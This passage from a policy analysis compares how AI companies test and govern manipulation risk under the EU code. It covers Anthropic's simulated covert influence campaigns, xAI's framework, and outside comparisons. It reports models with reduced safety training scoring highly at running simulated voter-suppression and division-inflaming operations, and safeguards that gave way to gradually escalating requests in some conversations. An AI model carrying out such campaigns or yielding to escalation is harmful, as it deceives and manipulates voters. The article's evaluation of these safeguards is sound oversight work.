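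For Opus 5, Anthropic made the simulation more realistic. The model now has to obtain phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts, it can read replies to its posts, and its operator may change the campaign's aim halfway through. There are also three levels of difficulty, which depend on the number of personas, the platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each level, or 48 runs per model, and reported the median score at the hardest level:

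| Model, with reduced safety training | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be "well below" the level needed to run an operation by itself, although the model earned 73% of the points in one scenario and 81% in the other. The judgment could still be right if the missing points were for the most important steps, or if real platforms are much harder to fool than simulated ones. But readers can't check it, because Anthropic doesn't give a score at which it would consider a model dangerous. The EU code requires measurable tiers, which would need such a score.

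The changes to the test also make it hard to track results over time. The April result was the average share of 70 criteria met, while the July result was a median score out of 32 points in a harder environment. Anthropic also ran older models through the new version, so models can be compared within the July results. But each time a company improves its test, it has to work out again which score counts as dangerous, and that gives it a chance to move the threshold.

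Unlike Google's trials with volunteers, the test covers the work of running a campaign, which includes keeping accounts alive, timing posts and responding to setbacks. OpenAI's experience with Russian and Iranian operations suggests that this work matters at least as much as eloquence. But the audience is simulated, so the test can't show whether the posts would change real people's minds. It also doesn't cover cases where a minister gets false briefings or a user becomes dependent on a chatbot.

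Anthropic tests its safeguards separately. The finished Opus 5 refused to take part in the simulated campaigns and declined all 300 harmful requests in an election test. In 120 longer conversations, where simulated users gradually escalated their demands, it responded appropriately 91% of the time. This weaker result is more relevant to the EU code because the code's entry on manipulation stresses influence over several exchanges. It also matters because someone planning a covert campaign is unlikely to give up after one refusal.

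### xAI's fourth risk

xAI's frameworks of August and December 2025 named malicious use and loss of control as the main risks. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, adds harmful manipulation and credits the term to the EU code in a footnote. It defines the risk as people misusing models with "high manipulative capabilities" in ways that could cause large-scale harm. The code's entry is broader, since it can also cover a model that manipulates people without anyone directing it.

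The framework then sets out a specific approach for CBRN, loss of control and cyber, but not for manipulation. For cyber, xAI describes benchmarks, testing whether the model's safeguards can be bypassed, training the model to refuse, filters and monitoring. For manipulation, readers have to infer from general statements about misuse how xAI would stop someone from using Grok to run fake accounts. Some related work appears under loss of control, where xAI says it trains its models against deception and sycophancy.

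xAI's general process does apply to manipulation. The company promises to gather outside information, evaluate the model, model the risk, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. These are the steps in the code's Measures 3.1 to 3.5, in the same order. It also promises not to release a model unless it judges the risks acceptable. It refers to risk tiers for each category but doesn't publish any, even for CBRN, so in this respect it treats manipulation no worse than the others.

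A company can adopt a heading like this with little effort. METR's example framework, which is in the public domain and free to copy, includes the code's definition of harmful manipulation and a key showing which passages come from the code and which from California's law. Filling in the manipulation tier, which METR left blank, is harder. xAI's treatment of manipulation stops at about the same point, though nothing suggests that xAI copied METR's text.

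xAI has done some testing, in the form of the word game it reported for Grok 4.20. But a legal duty to assess manipulation does little good if so weak a test is enough to satisfy it.

### What outside comparisons can detect

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes indicators of company practice. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists manipulation among Google's misuse risks, but not among the risks that OpenAI tracks or researches under its Preparedness Framework. That comparison dates from November 2025, two months after Google added its threshold and six months before OpenAI published its second framework. A new comparison of only the categories the companies name would show OpenAI catching up, even though it still has no public tier.

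*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic got the highest mark, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, mostly because the frameworks use words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. The vagueness about manipulation is therefore partly a general problem, and adding a category for manipulation would not be enough to fix it.

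SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practices found among its competitors. A developer could do the same for manipulation by combining Google's volunteer trials with Anthropic's simulated campaign and publishing the result that would count as dangerous. Both tests already exist, and publishing the threshold would mainly require a decision by the developer.

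SaferAI counts the commitments companies make on paper but does not assess how good they are or whether companies keep them. It concludes that the frameworks may do more to help companies improve their own methods than to help outsiders hold them to account. For example, an outsider can see that xAI has added a manipulation risk to its list, but not whether anyone at the company now works on it.

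*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the rules agree on methods but differ on what to govern. Most require companies to publish a framework, identify dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. A company that already has evaluators, outside testers and a release process can extend them fairly easily to a new risk such as manipulation, but it can also add manipulation to its list of risk categories and change nothing else.

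### Did the law cause the tests?

It is reasonable to argue that requiring developers to address a category of risk builds capacity over time. Someone at the company has to be responsible for the work, it is repeated for each major model, and outside evaluators learn how to do it. SaferAI also points out that when a developer commits to a specific measure, this is evidence against claims that the measure is impractical. Google has now tested manipulation on more than 10,000 people, so rivals can't plausibly claim that such trials are impossible to run, though they can still argue that the trials are a poor guide to real harm.

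Anthropic's record best fits the view that the legal duty has changed what developers do. Its December 2025 announcement didn't mention manipulation, but it followed with a scored test the following April and a more demanding one in July. Anthropic would have had little reason to rebuild the test after three months if the duty affected only what it wrote.

The evidence for the opposite view comes from OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI signed the code but added manipulation only to the document it wrote for regulators, not to its main framework. A company that thinks a risk category is misconceived has an incentive to do the minimum, and a section without a risk tier is close to that. Such a section could do some harm if legislators or customers assume it is based on a serious test.

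The dates don't show whether legal duties prompted the tests, because companies had other reasons to run them. Researchers at Google DeepMind were publishing on AI manipulation in 2024, before the code existed. Liu and colleagues in Shanghai updated their tests of persuasion and manipulation in February 2026 under a non-binding framework. Anthropic introduced its voter-suppression scenario seven months before the US midterms, when any AI company would have worried about being linked to election interference. Testing whether a model could run a campaign for several weeks would also have had little point until models could work by themselves for that long.

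The law's influence is clearest at OpenAI, which had publicly taken the opposite position, but the visible change there is a section added to a document. Google and Anthropic ran the most substantial tests, and both were already interested in the subject. The law therefore probably changed what companies write, and it may plausibly have sped up Anthropic's testing, but it is unproven that it made a reluctant company test seriously.

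### Evidence that would settle it

If a company ran a test it had no reason of its own to run, that would be good evidence that legal duties had changed what it does. Developers worry about elections because a scandal would hurt them. The EU code also covers the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, which gets less publicity. Google's published trials, Anthropic's simulation and xAI's word game don't test for it. If signatories began testing whether a model could mislead an official who relies on it for briefings, the code would be the obvious explanation.

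It would also help if companies announced what score counts as dangerous before testing a model. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of a dangerous level, as Anthropic did for Opus 5 and xAI for Grok 4.20, so those results don't show what the companies would do if a model reached one. Delaying a release, or setting new limits on how many conversations a customer could automate, would be much better evidence of a change in behavior than adding another section to a framework.

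Over the next few releases, researchers could compare signatories with companies that haven't signed. Meta is the most useful comparison, because it builds large models and refused to sign. But the AI Act still applies to Meta, so if it starts testing for manipulation, the reason could be the Act, competition or a change of mind.

The code's first review, due by about July 2027, could provide more evidence if the Commission made assessing manipulation risk optional. If companies then stopped testing for it, the duty must have been keeping the tests going. If they continued, either the duty had created a lasting practice or they would have tested anyway, and it would take internal budgets and staffing records to tell which.

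The AI Office receives the full frameworks, so it can already see whether a signatory has a manipulation tier. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler. Four months is too short to judge its record, because companies need time to reply and investigations take longer still.

The Office could learn a lot by asking every signatory what its manipulation tier is, how it chose that tier, and what its latest model scored. It could also run the same manipulation test on all their models. If it published even a summary of the answers, outsiders could compare companies by their tests instead of by the headings in their frameworks, and a company with a heading on manipulation but nothing under it would have to write a tier or explain why it had none.
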